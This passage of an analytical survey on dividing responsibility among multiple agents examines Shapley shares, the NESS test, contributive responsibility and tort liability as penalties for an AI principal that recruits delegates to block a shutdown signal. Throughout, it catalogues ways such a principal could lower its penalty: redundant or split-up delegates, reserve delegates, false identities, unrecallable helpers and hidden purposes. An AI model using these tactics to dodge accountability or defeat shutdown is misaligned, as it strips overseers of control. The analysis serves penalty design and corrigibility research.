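The westbound car has the larger share because it was more likely to stop if it braked. The shares add up to 0.88 instead of 1 because the cars would have crashed with probability 0.12 even if both had braked. Mu and Najib call the avoidable part, here 0.88, the attributable value.

They prove that the shares always add up to the attributable value, a property called efficiency. They also prove symmetry, meaning that agents who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, and the null-player property, meaning that an agent who never changes any group's value gets 0.

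Three further results, about defining the outcome more broadly, are false as stated. Suppose two agents both choose action a. Each has a share of 1/2 in the outcome "both chose a". Mu and Najib's monotonicity result implies that nobody's share falls when the outcome is broadened to "agent 1 chose a", but agent 2's share drops to 0. A designer therefore can't assume that describing the harm more broadly makes the penalty stricter for everyone.

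### Agents that trade reward against their share

Mu and Najib then let each agent maximize its expected reward minus a penalty of λ times its share. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Their method treats the probability of each action as an unknown. It first finds the strategies that satisfy a given condition on the outcome, then solves equations that hold at an equilibrium, where all the actions an agent mixes between must be equally good for it. They prove that the memory this needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, although the running time may grow much faster.

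The paper's numerical example is unreliable, because its formulas give both cars a share of 0 when neither brakes, instead of 0.64 and 0.24. To see how the idea works in a simpler case, suppose that not braking saves each car time worth 1, that λ is 10, and that crashing affects the cars' payoffs only through the penalty. By the definition above, the westbound car's share for not braking is 0.48 if the northbound car brakes and 0.64 if it doesn't. Its penalty would be at least 4.8, which is more than the time saved is worth, so it brakes. When the westbound car brakes, the northbound car's share for not braking is only 0.08. Its penalty would be 0.8, which is less than the time saved is worth, so it doesn't brake.

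At this equilibrium the cars crash with probability 0.20, compared with 0.12 if both brake. The designer would need a λ above 12.5 to make the northbound car brake as well. A fair division of the total can still leave an agent with a share too small to deter it.

### From a group's blame to each member's

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner left open how to divide the blame for overfishing among a group of fishermen. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) take up this question in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. They first define a group's blameworthiness by comparing what happened with what its members could have brought about by coordinating. The formula has the same form as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, but the cost of an alternative includes the cost of coordinating.

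In their version of the example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and the fish die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. As a group, the fishermen are very blameworthy if they could easily have agreed on limits or fines. If no two of them speak the same language, the difficulty of coordinating may bring the group's blameworthiness close to 0.

The second step divides the group's blameworthiness among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern require that the shares add up to the total, that renaming the agents doesn't change their shares, and that an agent's share never falls when its contribution to every group rises or stays the same. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three requirements. If the 100 fishermen are alike and the group's blameworthiness is 1, each gets 1/100.

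Both the total and each agent's share depend on beliefs, as a committee example shows. Seven members vote on a bill that requires four votes, and five vote no. One of the five thought that each of the others would vote yes with probability 0.6, and that members could raise these probabilities by applying social pressure. By her beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and her own share is 0.073. If she had thought the pressure would be less effective, the committee's blameworthiness would be 0.317, but her share would rise to 0.079 because her own vote would matter more. The total is therefore fixed only for a given set of beliefs. If each agent's share is calculated from its own beliefs, the shares need not add up to a fixed total.

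A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a share of 0.022, because she too could have pressured the others. A penalty on this share, like one on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, would give agents a reason to intervene in what others do.

One can also reject the idea that blame always divides. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, with no ingredient accounting for a definite fraction of it. Cooper would presumably deny that individual shares must add up to the group's blame. This objection matters less for a penalty than for a moral theory, because the penalty's designer can choose a division for its effects on behaviour.

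*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses the Shapley value to divide a team's reward among language-model agents without rewarding free-riders. It assumes a fixed set of agents, but a principal can choose which agents take part.

### The principal's share

None of these works covers a principal that recruits its own delegates, so the shares below come from a new calculation. Suppose all n delegates act, and H occurs only if the principal launches them and at least t of them act.

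A group's value is 1 if it contains the principal and at least t delegates. Otherwise it is 0, because the agents outside the group could have prevented H. Now let the principal and the delegates join in a random order. The principal raises the value from 0 to 1 if at least t delegates have joined before it. The number of delegates ahead of it is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n. Of these n + 1 possibilities, n + 1 − t are at least t, so

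principal's share = (n + 1 − t) / (n + 1)

The delegates divide the remaining t/(n + 1) equally.

Friedenberg and Halpern's approach gives the same shares if coordination has no cost. They consider which groups could have prevented H instead of which could have guaranteed it, but reversing the order in which agents join turns one calculation into the other.

If any one of n delegates is enough, the principal's share is n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 with one delegate and 10/11 with ten. Redundancy now raises the principal's penalty, because the delegates can replace one another but not the principal. If each channel works with probability 0.3, going from one delegate to ten raises the principal's share from 0.15 to about 0.70.

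The share also doesn't depend on how the principal divides up its conduct. The rule scores an agent's whole strategy, so ten separate launches give the same share as one command, and a plan to retry makes no difference.

But if H requires all ten delegates, the principal's share is only 1/11, because every participant is then equally necessary and the rule gives each the same share.

| How ten delegates bring about H | Principal's share | Each delegate's share |
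|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 1/110 ≈ 0.01 |
| Any four are enough, but no fewer | 7/11 ≈ 0.64 | 2/55 ≈ 0.04 |
| Two chains of five, either enough | 8/33 ≈ 0.24 | 5/66 ≈ 0.08 |
| All ten must act, together or in a chain | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the principal a degree of 1 in every row. Dividing a fixed total closes the loophole that redundancy opens in the delegates' scores, but it opens another for the principal, which can reduce its share by splitting the job into parts and giving each part to a different delegate. Suppose the principal gains 0.3 from the plan and receives a penalty equal to its share. It would not launch the plan with only one delegate, because the penalty would be 1/2, but it would launch it with three if all three were necessary, because the penalty would then be 1/4.

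A plan that requires every delegate fails if any one of them does, but the principal can recover most of the lost reliability by using a larger team. If it launches a hundred delegates and H requires ninety-one, the plan still works if any nine fail, just as it would with ten delegates when one is enough. The principal's share is 10/101, or about 0.10, instead of 10/11. This requires enough delegates, but an agent that can copy itself or act under several identities may have no shortage of them.

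An agent can also be necessary by doing nothing. Suppose any one of ten delegates is enough, but each of nine overseers could have stopped the plan and did not. H required every overseer's inaction as much as it required the launch, so the principal and the overseers get equal shares of almost exactly 1/10. Even a single overseer reduces the principal's share from 0.91 to 0.49. The more people could have stopped the principal, the smaller its penalty, which is perverse for a penalty meant to protect shutdown. A designer could leave the overseers out of the calculation, but this would not help with delegates that really are necessary.

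Outside parties that also cause H dilute the principal's share too. Suppose there are m of them, and any one would have been enough. The principal then makes a difference only if it joins before all the outsiders and after at least one delegate, so its share is

1/(m + 1) − 1/(n + m + 1)

With nine outsiders and ten delegates this is 1/20, half the 1/10 it gets under Chockler and Halpern's measure.

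A fixed total does help when a principal lowers its score under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure by signing a contract that makes it costly not to launch. Suppose the contract reduces the principal's blameworthiness from 1 to 0.2. The group's blameworthiness is still 1 if all ten delegates could have agreed to hold back at no cost. The principal's Shapley share falls to about 0.18, and the delegates bear the other 0.82. The blame no longer disappears, but the principal still avoids most of it.

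### Why a different formula would not be enough

The low share for the principal does not depend on the details of the Shapley value. Suppose a rule gives out shares that add up to at most 1 and treats identical agents alike. If n identical contributors each get a share s, then n × s is at most 1, so

s ≤ 1/n

No rule with these two properties can give any of ten identical delegates more than 1/10 of the total. When H requires the principal and all ten delegates, the principal is one of eleven identical contributors, and no such rule can give it more than 1/11. "Identical" refers only to what each agent could bring about or prevent, so the calculation ignores the fact that the principal recruited the others.

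Any fix therefore has to give up one of the two properties or add something to the division. One option is to drop the fixed total and let the shares add up to more than 1. Another is to keep the total but give the principal, who set up the plan, a larger share than agents who were merely necessary to it.

The third is to divide the total as before and then charge the delegates' shares back to the principal. In the running example, the principal always gets 1, because it and its delegates hold the whole total between them. The principal would therefore gain nothing by changing the number of delegates or how many of them H requires. Charging back requires a record of which delegates belong to which principal. It also does little about the shares that go to outsiders. With nine outsiders and ten redundant delegates, the principal and its delegates have a combined share of only 0.08.

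### Does doing better ever cost an agent more?

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), written before their work on actual causes, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic compared several ways to divide blame for a team's poor performance. They proposed a requirement called performance monotonicity. If everyone else's behaviour stays the same, an agent should not get more blame for behaving in a way that leads to an equal or better result.

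Suppose the delegates always obey, and the principal can bring about H for certain in several ways. The result is equally bad in each case, so a performance-monotonic rule must give the principal the same blame for all of them, and the principal cannot lower its score by choosing a different arrangement. The Shapley value fails this requirement, since the principal's share can be 10/11 or 1/11 for the same result.

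Triantafyllou and colleagues examined five rules:

- The Shapley value averages an agent's contributions over all orders of joining.
- The Banzhaf index averages them over all groups, with equal weight on each group.
- Marginal contribution is how much the agent could have improved the result by changing only its own behaviour.
- Average participation takes the improvement each group could have made, divides it equally among the members who can make a difference in some group, and averages over all groups.
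- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without charging any group more than the loss it could have prevented.

Applying them to the running example gives the principal these scores:

| Rule | Any one of ten delegates is enough | All ten are necessary | Performance monotonic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 10/11 | 1/11 | No |
| Banzhaf index | 1,023/1,024 | 1/1,024 | No |
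| Average participation | 1/11 | 1/11 | In a weaker form |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 | No |

Only marginal contribution fully meets the requirement. It is in effect the but-for test, and it has no fixed total. If all ten delegates are necessary, each of the eleven agents gets 1.

Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced average participation as a compromise, but it does badly here. The principal's score is 1/(n + 1) regardless of how many delegates H requires, so every extra delegate lowers it. The weaker form of performance monotonicity doesn't prevent this, because it only compares behaviours that leave the same agents able to make a difference, and launching more delegates changes which agents those are.

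Max-efficient rationality is more promising. When all ten delegates are necessary, it allows many divisions of the blame, and the designer has to choose one. The designer could single out the principal by always choosing the division that gives it the most blame. The principal would then get 1 in both columns, and the blame assigned would still never exceed the total.

### The price of performance monotonicity

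Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can be performance monotonic while also distributing the whole loss, treating identical agents alike and giving no blame to agents who make no difference to any group. To see why, suppose two agents must each carry out a safety check to avoid a harm, and the first skips its check.

If only the first agent skips its check, only its behaviour needed to change to avoid the harm, so the second agent gets 0. If both skip, they could have avoided the harm only by both doing their checks. They are identical, so each gets 1/2. These shares violate performance monotonicity, which requires the second agent's blame to be the same in both cases because the harm occurs either way.

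Many people would prefer the Shapley value here, since an agent that skipped its check seems more to blame than one that didn't. A performance-monotonic rule has to ignore this difference. If one of ten redundant delegates holds back, it makes no contribution to H and gets 0. If it acts, H still occurs, so its blame must still be 0. By the same argument, the principal gets 0 if outsiders were certain to cause H anyway. The requirement stops a principal from gaming its score by rearranging its own delegates, but it leaves the delegates unpenalized and lets the principal escape blame when the harm would have happened anyway.

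In one of the simulations testing the rules, four agents each chose between two actions, and the team did well only if enough of them chose the right one. All four chose the wrong one. Marginal contribution assigned no blame to anyone when success required at least two agents to change, but the Shapley value distributed the whole loss however many had to change.

In another simulation, two agents jointly steered one character across a grid. One chose the moves, and the other could override them for a small penalty. The overriding agent planned using a model of its partner, whose accuracy the researchers varied. It performed best when the model was correct, and marginal contribution and average participation gave it the least blame in that case. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not, so an agent that wanted to minimize its share under either of them would have had a reason to perform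 worse.

Marginal contribution has a weakness when investigators are unsure how the agents behaved. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that uncertainty should never increase anyone's blame, based on the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. When they applied this principle in the simulations, marginal contribution fell to zero for everyone even at fairly low levels of uncertainty, while the Shapley value still assigned some blame. They warn that assigning too little blame can encourage bad behaviour. A principal penalised according to marginal contribution could lower its score by making its conduct harder to observe.

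## Should every contributor bear the whole responsibility?

If scores need not add up to a fixed total, a designer can penalize every contributor to H as though it had acted alone. The principal and each of the ten delegates would then receive a penalty of 1, and launching more delegates would not lower anyone's score. Some philosophers think responsibility works this way, and tort law has a similar rule. This approach removes the reward for redundancy, but it also penalizes trivial contributors in full, and an agent that has already incurred the full penalty has no further reason to stop.

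### The pie fallacy

In 1985, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman denied that anyone's responsibility shrinks merely because others are responsible too. People often speak of sharing responsibility as though every outcome came with a fixed amount of it. Zimmerman compared this picture to a pie, from which each person gets a smaller slice as more people join in. The mistake he described is now called the pie fallacy.

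Suppose A shoots and kills someone. Now suppose B shoots the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. A's intention, knowledge and lethal shot are the same in both cases. If A's responsibility depends only on facts about A, the death and the relation between them, B's shot cannot reduce it.

The answer is less obvious if it takes both bullets to kill the victim. Zimmerman thought that A is fully responsible here too, because any shot kills only if other conditions hold, such as a clear path to the victim and no bulletproof vest. He saw no reason why it should matter that one of these conditions is another person's act.

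One can accept Zimmerman's view of the first case and reject his view of the second. On this view, the missing vest is a background condition, but B's shot is a cause in its own right. A's shot was not enough to kill the hardy victim, so A only contributed to the killing and is less responsible for it. This still doesn't mean that A and B share a fixed amount of responsibility, because A's responsibility would fall by the same amount if the second gun had gone off by itself and nobody else were responsible.

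| Case | Zimmerman | Revised view | Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shoots alone | Full | Full | 1 |
| Either bullet would have killed | Full | Full | 1/2 |
| It took both bullets | Full | Partial | 1 |

The revised view and Chockler and Halpern's measure disagree about both cases with two shooters. Someone who holds the revised view can object that the measure rests on the pie fallacy, and some evidence supports this. Chockler and Halpern concede that a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 result may feel less responsible than the only voter in a 1–0 result, although both have degree 1. If extra voters seem to dilute responsibility even when every winning vote is pivotal, the intuition about the 11–0 election may also be about the number of people.

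This criticism applies more to the intuition than to the measure, whose degrees need not add up to a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern themselves suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

The revised view has a serious drawback as a basis for penalties, because a principal could lower every score by making more participants necessary. If H requires all ten delegates, for example, each of them only contributes to it. The Shapley value has the same problem, and only Zimmerman's stricter position avoids it.

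The revised view is also less reliable about the principal. Suppose A lights the fuse of a bomb, the fuse goes out, and a passing enemy of the victim relights it. A seems less responsible for the death than if the first fuse had burned down. But A would seem no more responsible if lightning had relit the fuse, so the enemy's responsibility can't be the explanation. On the revised view, A is less responsible because lighting the fuse was not enough to cause the death.

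Whether an act was enough depends on what we treat as normal. If a principal's delegates always obey, launching them is enough for H, and the principal is fully responsible. If they decide for themselves, their choices look more like the passer-by's. Halpern gives an example of a similar distinction from legal doctrine, in which Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Anne is a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he was malicious. Under such a rule, a principal could reduce its responsibility by recruiting delegates that want H for their own reasons.

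The delegates, however, cannot escape responsibility by blaming the principal, because the principal can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. A delegate that weighed the reasons for acting and then acted is responsible for what it did, whoever supplied the reasons. It is not responsible only if the principal controlled it so completely that it was not responding to reasons at all.

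### Who counts as a contributor?

A designer who wants to hold every contributor fully responsible needs a test for who contributed. Under the but-for test, none of ten redundant delegates counts as a contributor. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, argue that this test is inadequate even though it dominates modern philosophy, law and economics, and they favour the NESS test. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test in 1985. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, he built on a largely identical test from Hart and Honoré and on work by the philosopher J. L. Mackie.

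An event passes the test, which Beckers also uses, if it belongs to a set of actual events that is sufficient for the outcome but would not be without that event.

Each of ten redundant delegates passes the test. The first delegate's act is sufficient for H by itself, so it can be the only member of the set, and removing it leaves the set empty. If H requires four delegates, the first passes as a member of any set of four that includes it. If H requires all ten, the set must contain them all. Redundancy makes no difference because we can leave the spare delegates out of the set.

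The principal passes too. Its launch and the delegates' obedience are together sufficient for H, and their obedience alone is not. The principal still passes if nine outside parties also cause H, because we can leave them out. In that case, Chockler and Halpern's measure would reduce the principal's degree of responsibility to 1/10.

Moral responsibility requires more than passing a causal test. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) require that an agent pass the NESS test, that it chose its act autonomously, and that it was reasonable to demand that it act otherwise, which they call "avoidance potential". Each delegate that could have refused meets all of these conditions, however many others took part. Braham and van Hees use their theory to answer what political theorists call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding individuals responsible for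 what many people did together. Beckers defines responsibility along the same lines, but objects that Braham and van Hees define causation with game theory instead of causal models.

The NESS test has a gap, because it doesn't define "sufficient". Halpern illustrates this with a case Wright also discussed. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Only David killed her. Yet the poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for her death, and the drinking alone does not, so the poisoning appears to qualify as a cause. Wright answers that the sufficient set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect, but she wasn't. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death either way, because if she isn't alive when the poison would take effect, she is already dead.

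Defenders of the test respond that the set must be causally sufficient. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* contrasts this with merely analytical or empirical sufficiency. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, also distinguish causal sufficiency from sufficiency under the laws of nature, although they call Wright's account of causation the most successful and influential in recent years. Halpern thinks a proper definition of causal sufficiency would need structural equations, in which case the NESS test would depend on the modeller's choices as much as his own definition of causation does.

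A principal can exploit the difference between Claire and David by telling its delegates to wait, as it could under Beckers's measure. In the earlier case, where outsiders block the signal with probability 0.9, waiting cuts the principal's expected full charge from 0.972 to about 0.097 without making H less likely. Charging contributors in full therefore stops a principal from gaining by having many delegates, but the principal can still gain by keeping them in reserve.

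### Contributive responsibility in planning

Parker and colleagues adopt a similar test because active and passive responsibility can both fail when an outcome is overdetermined. They base it on Braham and van Hees's account and call it contributive responsibility. An agent is contributively responsible for an outcome that occurred if the agent belongs to some group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, whatever everyone else did, and the actions of the group's other members did not guarantee it on their own.

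Each of the three men who push the car off the cliff is contributively responsible, because any two of them can guarantee the fall but one alone cannot. The same reasoning applies to three delegates when H requires two of them.

Parker and colleagues prove that this notion is complete, meaning that if an avoidable outcome occurs, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. They start with the group of all agents, whose actions together guarantee the outcome, and remove agents one at a time until nobody is left. The empty group cannot guarantee an avoidable outcome, so removing one of the agents must have ended the guarantee, and that agent is contributively responsible.

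Completeness ensures that somebody is responsible, but not necessarily the principal. As with passive responsibility, a principal that instructs existing agents escapes responsibility if their fixed plans include blocking the signal regardless of the instruction. Every group that includes the principal and guarantees H would then still guarantee it without the principal, so only the delegates are contributively responsible.

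Contributive responsibility can be hard to establish after the fact because the number of groups containing a given agent doubles with each agent added. With one principal and ten delegates, each agent belongs to 1,024 possible groups. Anticipating contributive responsibility is easier, because an agent that might become contributively responsible might also become passively responsible. If a group guarantees H with a certain delegate but not without it, the agents outside the group could act in a way that leaves H dependent on that delegate. An agent that doesn't know what others will do has to allow for this, so it only needs to check for passive responsibility.

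This equivalence completes the proof of their result about coordination. Suppose no agent's plan could make it passively responsible for an outcome. If the outcome occurred without being inevitable, some agent would be contributively responsible for it, and that agent's plan could then have made it passively responsible, which contradicts the starting point. The outcome therefore does not occur. The result depends on these assumptions:

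- every agent follows a plan under which it could not become passively responsible for the outcome;
- the agents have some combination of plans that avoids the outcome;
- every agent knows what all the agents are able to do, considers the true starting situation possible, and rules out no plan that the others might follow; and
- the starting situation and the agents' actions fully determine what happens.

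Parker and colleagues say their result shows that agents which minimize their anticipated responsibility can often guarantee that a bad outcome does not occur. The word "often" matters because the theorem applies only if agents eliminate the risk of passive responsibility, and they may have no plan that does. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and must each choose the left or the right side without communicating. Whichever side a driver picks, the other might pick the side that leads to a collision, which the first driver could have avoided by choosing differently. Neither driver can eliminate the risk of passive responsibility, so the theorem does not apply.

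In the running example, every agent has a safe plan. A delegate can hold back, and the principal can launch nobody. If they all do so, and nobody else blocks the signal, H does not occur. Even if only the principal planned this way, it would launch none of its delegates, however many it had, as long as it thought the signal might otherwise work. It would also gain nothing by telling its delegates to wait, since it would have to consider that the outsiders might fail. The anticipated test therefore closes a loophole that a charge based on actual contributions leaves open. Its drawback is that it ignores probabilities, so it forbids an act with a one-in-a-billion chance of allowing H as firmly as one that makes H nearly certain.

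### Joint and several liability

Courts have long had to decide what to do when several people each did enough to cause a loss. Chockler and Halpern consider a case in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at Ned's $100 bottle and break it. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken the bottle, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, so one might expect each to owe $50.

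American tort law sometimes considers degrees of responsibility below 1 inappropriate, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. They report the principle that a defendant's responsibility does not decrease just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. They add that a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible even if Suzy's rock arrived first, although their own measure gives him 0. A penalty that followed the courts here would also apply to delegates held in reserve.

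Joint and several liability differs from charging every contributor in full, because Ned can recover only $100 in total. Suppose ten people had thrown rocks and he picked one at random to sue. Each thrower's expected payment would be only $10, the amount Chockler and Halpern's fraction would assign. The rule ensures that the victim is paid, but it fully deters each thrower only if each expects to be the one who pays. A penalty on AI agents does not have to compensate anyone, so a designer can impose the full charge on all eleven agents in the running example.

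The legal debate also separates questions that a single score combines. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, distinguishes whether someone caused an injury, whether they are legally responsible for it, and what they ultimately have to pay. A court could accept the NESS test as an account of causation and still divide the payment. Similarly, Zimmerman's argument is about responsibility, so one could agree with it and still hold that penalties should be smaller when more agents are involved.

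### What full charges would cost

Full charges discourage delegates from taking part when a principal recruits them, which is what a designer would want. Under a penalty on degree of blame, a delegate that gained 0.2 by taking part agreed once it knew that it was one of ten. Under full charges it refuses, because its expected charge is higher than its gain. That charge equals the probability that its own channel works, which is 0.3 regardless of how many other delegates there are.

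The same rule charges a winning voter in an 11–0 election as much as one in a 6–5 election. Each of the eleven votes belongs to a set of six that was enough to win, so each voter receives a charge of 1. The total charge rises from 6 to 11 although the result is the same, and with 1,001 unanimous voters it would be 1,001.

Even a very small contributor can also end up bearing full responsibility. Halpern describes an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter may split the block, the second is a cause of a unanimous result, because the single vote could have decided the election if the block had been split evenly. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the second voter a responsibility of 1/2, which already seems high, and full responsibility would raise it to 1.

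Whether a small contributor is charged at all can depend on what the modeller assumes another contributor could have done. In a case that Halpern takes from Wright, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another 13, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. If the first defendant could only have discharged 15 units or none, the second's discharge does not complete any sufficient set, so it is not a cause. If the first could also have discharged 4 units, the second's discharge is a cause. With full charges, this modelling choice determines whether the second defendant's penalty is 0 or 1. Grading would make the choice less important.

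Full charges can also discourage useful activity. Suppose a river can absorb waste from 500 factories, the death of the river is a loss of 600, and each factory gains 1 by operating. One factory believes there is a 1 per cent chance that 600 factories, including itself, will operate, and that otherwise the river is safe. Its expected full charge is 0.01 × 600 = 6, so it closes, although closing does not change whether the river dies. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, its responsibility if all 600 operate is 1/100, because 99 others would have to close before it became pivotal. Its expected charge would then be 0.06, and it would stay open.

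A different problem arises when the principal is willing to accept the full charge. Suppose H is worth 1.5 to the principal and the charge for contributing to it is 1, so the principal gains 0.5 whenever H occurs. With one delegate, H has a probability of 0.3 and the expected gain is 0.15. With ten, the probability is 0.972 and the expected gain is about 0.49. The charge no longer gives the principal a reason to add delegates, but a principal that is not deterred from launching one still gains by adding more, because each makes H more likely. If the first delegate were certain to succeed, the other nine would add nothing to the charge.

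This problem also arises under the but-for test, where the principal has degree 1 too. A larger charge would deter more principals. Making the charge depend on how long the signal stays ineffective would also give a principal that had already caused H a reason to undo it.

### The case for grading

The best argument for grading responsibility by pivotality comes from the factories. When no single agent's restraint would help, penalizing each agent heavily may only discourage useful work. A graded penalty is largest when one agent acting differently would have prevented the harm, and a designer with limited resources should want to concentrate deterrence there.

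Grading responsibility makes delegates cheaper to recruit for a harm only when they have something to gain besides the principal's payment, such as completing tasks of their own. In the simplest version of the running example, ten delegates with degree 1/10 have a combined score of 1, the same as a single delegate. If each demanded payment equal to its penalty, the principal would pay as much for ten as for one.

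Grading also matches ordinary judgements to some extent, since people hold a worker less responsible when replacements were available. But Halpern says legal applications may have different requirements.

A measure of responsibility that suits one purpose may not suit another. People who assign praise, divide compensation or explain an accident usually do so after the event, when nobody can change the number of causes. Someone who alone saved a project can reasonably get more praise than one of twenty people who would each have saved it. Compensation must not exceed the loss. An explanation can focus on whatever its audience can change. In Halpern's example, a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash. Most people would blame the drinking, but a road engineer might point to the sharp bend and a politician to the legal drinking age.

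Deterrence is different because the agent considers its score before it acts. If the score falls as the number of causes grows, the agent can lower it by adding causes. A designer can avoid this by basing the penalty on something that redundancy does not reduce, and using pivotality only to explain what happened and to decide which components to make more robust.

That penalty could still be graded. In a passage quoted by McHugh (2020), in *Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees say that degrees of responsibility depend on initiative, authority, voluntariness and what the agent stood to gain, as well as the size of a causal contribution. A principal has all of the initiative and most of the authority, however many delegates it launches. These qualities are harder to measure than the number of changes in a causal model, and a principal might try to disguise them, for instance by giving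 vague instructions so that its delegates appear to have taken the initiative.

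## Who should count as one agent, and can diffusion be designed out?

A designer who wants to assign delegates' shares of responsibility back to their principal needs to know which delegates belong to it. With that information, the designer could also make a simpler repair by scoring the principal and its delegates as one agent. Deciding who belongs to the unit is hard, because a principal can exploit any rule that leaves out some of its delegates. Another approach is to design decision procedures in which at most one agent is responsible for any outcome. Such procedures exist, but using them means giving up redundant safeguards.

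### Ten delegates as one unit

To score a group, we change all of its members' acts at once. If all ten delegates hold back, H does not occur and nobody outside the group has to act differently, so k = 0 and the group's degree of responsibility is 1. The result is the same whether H requires four delegates or all ten, and when the delegates form a chain. An eleventh delegate would also belong to the group, so the group's degree would stay at 1.

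If the causal model includes the fact that the principal launched all ten delegates, grouping them doesn't raise the principal's score, which is already 1. Grouping helps when that link is missing or hard to prove, or when the designer also wants to penalize the delegates.

The grouping has to be nearly complete, though. Suppose any one delegate is enough, and the rule overlooks u of the ten and treats them as outsiders. All u must then hold back before the unit becomes pivotal, so

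unit's degree = 1/(u + 1)

If the rule leaves out one delegate, the score is halved, and if it leaves out nine, the score falls to 1/10. If H requires four delegates, leaving out three has no effect, because those three could not bring about H alone.

Grouping too many agents together causes the opposite error. If nine unconnected parties also cause H, the principal's degree of responsibility is 1/10, but it rises to 1 if the rule groups those parties with the principal.

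### Four rules for grouping

The measures of responsibility discussed so far take the list of agents as given, so a designer would have to supply the rule. It could group agents by any of the following:

- common creation, so that an agent and everything it builds count as one;
- continuing control, so that an agent and whatever it can still direct count as one;
- shared policy, so that all instances of the same model count as one;
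- shared purpose, so that everyone pursuing the same aim counts as one.

We can test each rule on a subagent the principal built, a copy of the principal that the developer started separately, a human the principal hired, and an independent party that would have acted anyway.

| Rule | Subagent | Separate copy | Hired human | Independent party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common creation | In | Out, unless a shared creator counts | Out | Out |
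| Continuing control | In until the principal lets go | Out | In while the principal can direct the work | Out |
| Shared policy | In if it runs the same model | In | Out | In if it runs the same model |
| Shared purpose | In if it has the same aim | In if it has the same aim | In if the human shares the aim | In if it has the same aim |

If agents are grouped by who created them, the principal is assigned too little responsibility when it recruits delegates instead of building them, and too much when someone else takes over a subagent and turns it to another use. If sharing a creator is enough, every instance of a developer's model also belongs to one unit, including those working for unrelated customers. But the rule helps with shutdown, because a principal can't escape responsibility for what it built by releasing it. Soares and colleagues also put the burden on the creator by requiring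 that a corrigible system create only corrigible agents.

A test of continuing control counts a hired human as part of the principal's unit, but it gives the principal a reason to launch delegates that it cannot recall, since those fall outside the unit. This is a serious fault in a penalty meant to protect shutdown, because it makes the plan harder to stop. The definition of "control" also matters, because if the ability to stop an agent were enough, the people who hold the off switch would control the principal and the rule would count them as part of its unit.

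Counting agents by shared policy handles a case that the other rules handle badly. Suppose ten users each start a copy of the same model, and all ten copies block the signal without communicating. Each copy has a degree of responsibility of 1/10, but a single change to their common policy would have stopped them all, so the policy has degree 1. The policy's degree is the relevant one for a developer who trains the model, because training affects every copy. The rule assigns too little responsibility when a principal gives the work to a different model or to a human. It assigns too much when one instance is held responsible for what another did only because that other instance's user deceived it.

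A shared-purpose rule groups a principal with a hired human who knows what the work is for and wants the same result. A principal can avoid being grouped with its delegates by telling them nothing and giving each a harmless-looking piece of the job. The rule also groups strangers who happen to want the same thing. Requiring an agreement between them would fix that, but a party that would have acted anyway may also agree. If that party's action and the principal's are each sufficient for H, the agreement raises the principal's degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 1 without making H any more likely.

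A designer could combine the rules by grouping the principal with every agent it ever created, directed or made an agreement with. The principal would then gain nothing by giving up control, switching models or hiding its purpose, and independent parties would stay outside the unit. The combined rule would still assign too much responsibility in the cases of the stolen subagent and the unnecessary agreement. It would also miss a principal that only makes it known how someone could block the signal, then waits.

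### Gaining by posing as several players

Game theorists have studied a similar problem, called false-name manipulation, in which one player gains by posing as several. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) examines games in which each player has a weight and a group wins if its total weight reaches a quota. A power index measures each player's influence on the result. One such index, the Shapley–Shubik index, is the Shapley value applied to these games. If the weights represent work towards H, this index gives each agent's share of a fixed total of responsibility. Unlike players in most such games, who usually want a high index, an agent avoiding blame wants a low one.

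In the examples, three players each have weight 2, and one splits into two identities of weight 1 each.

| Quota | Index before the split | Combined index after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With a quota of 6, both identities are necessary, so the split increases the player's total index. With a quota of 5, the other two players need only one of them, so the identities are redundant and their combined index is half the player's original index.

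Aziz and colleagues prove limits on these changes. In a game with n players, a player who splits into two can multiply their index by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2, but can also divide it by as much as (n + 1)/2. (This fraction is inverted in the statement of the theorem but correct in the proof.) With ten players, a split can therefore reduce a share from 1/10 to 1/55.

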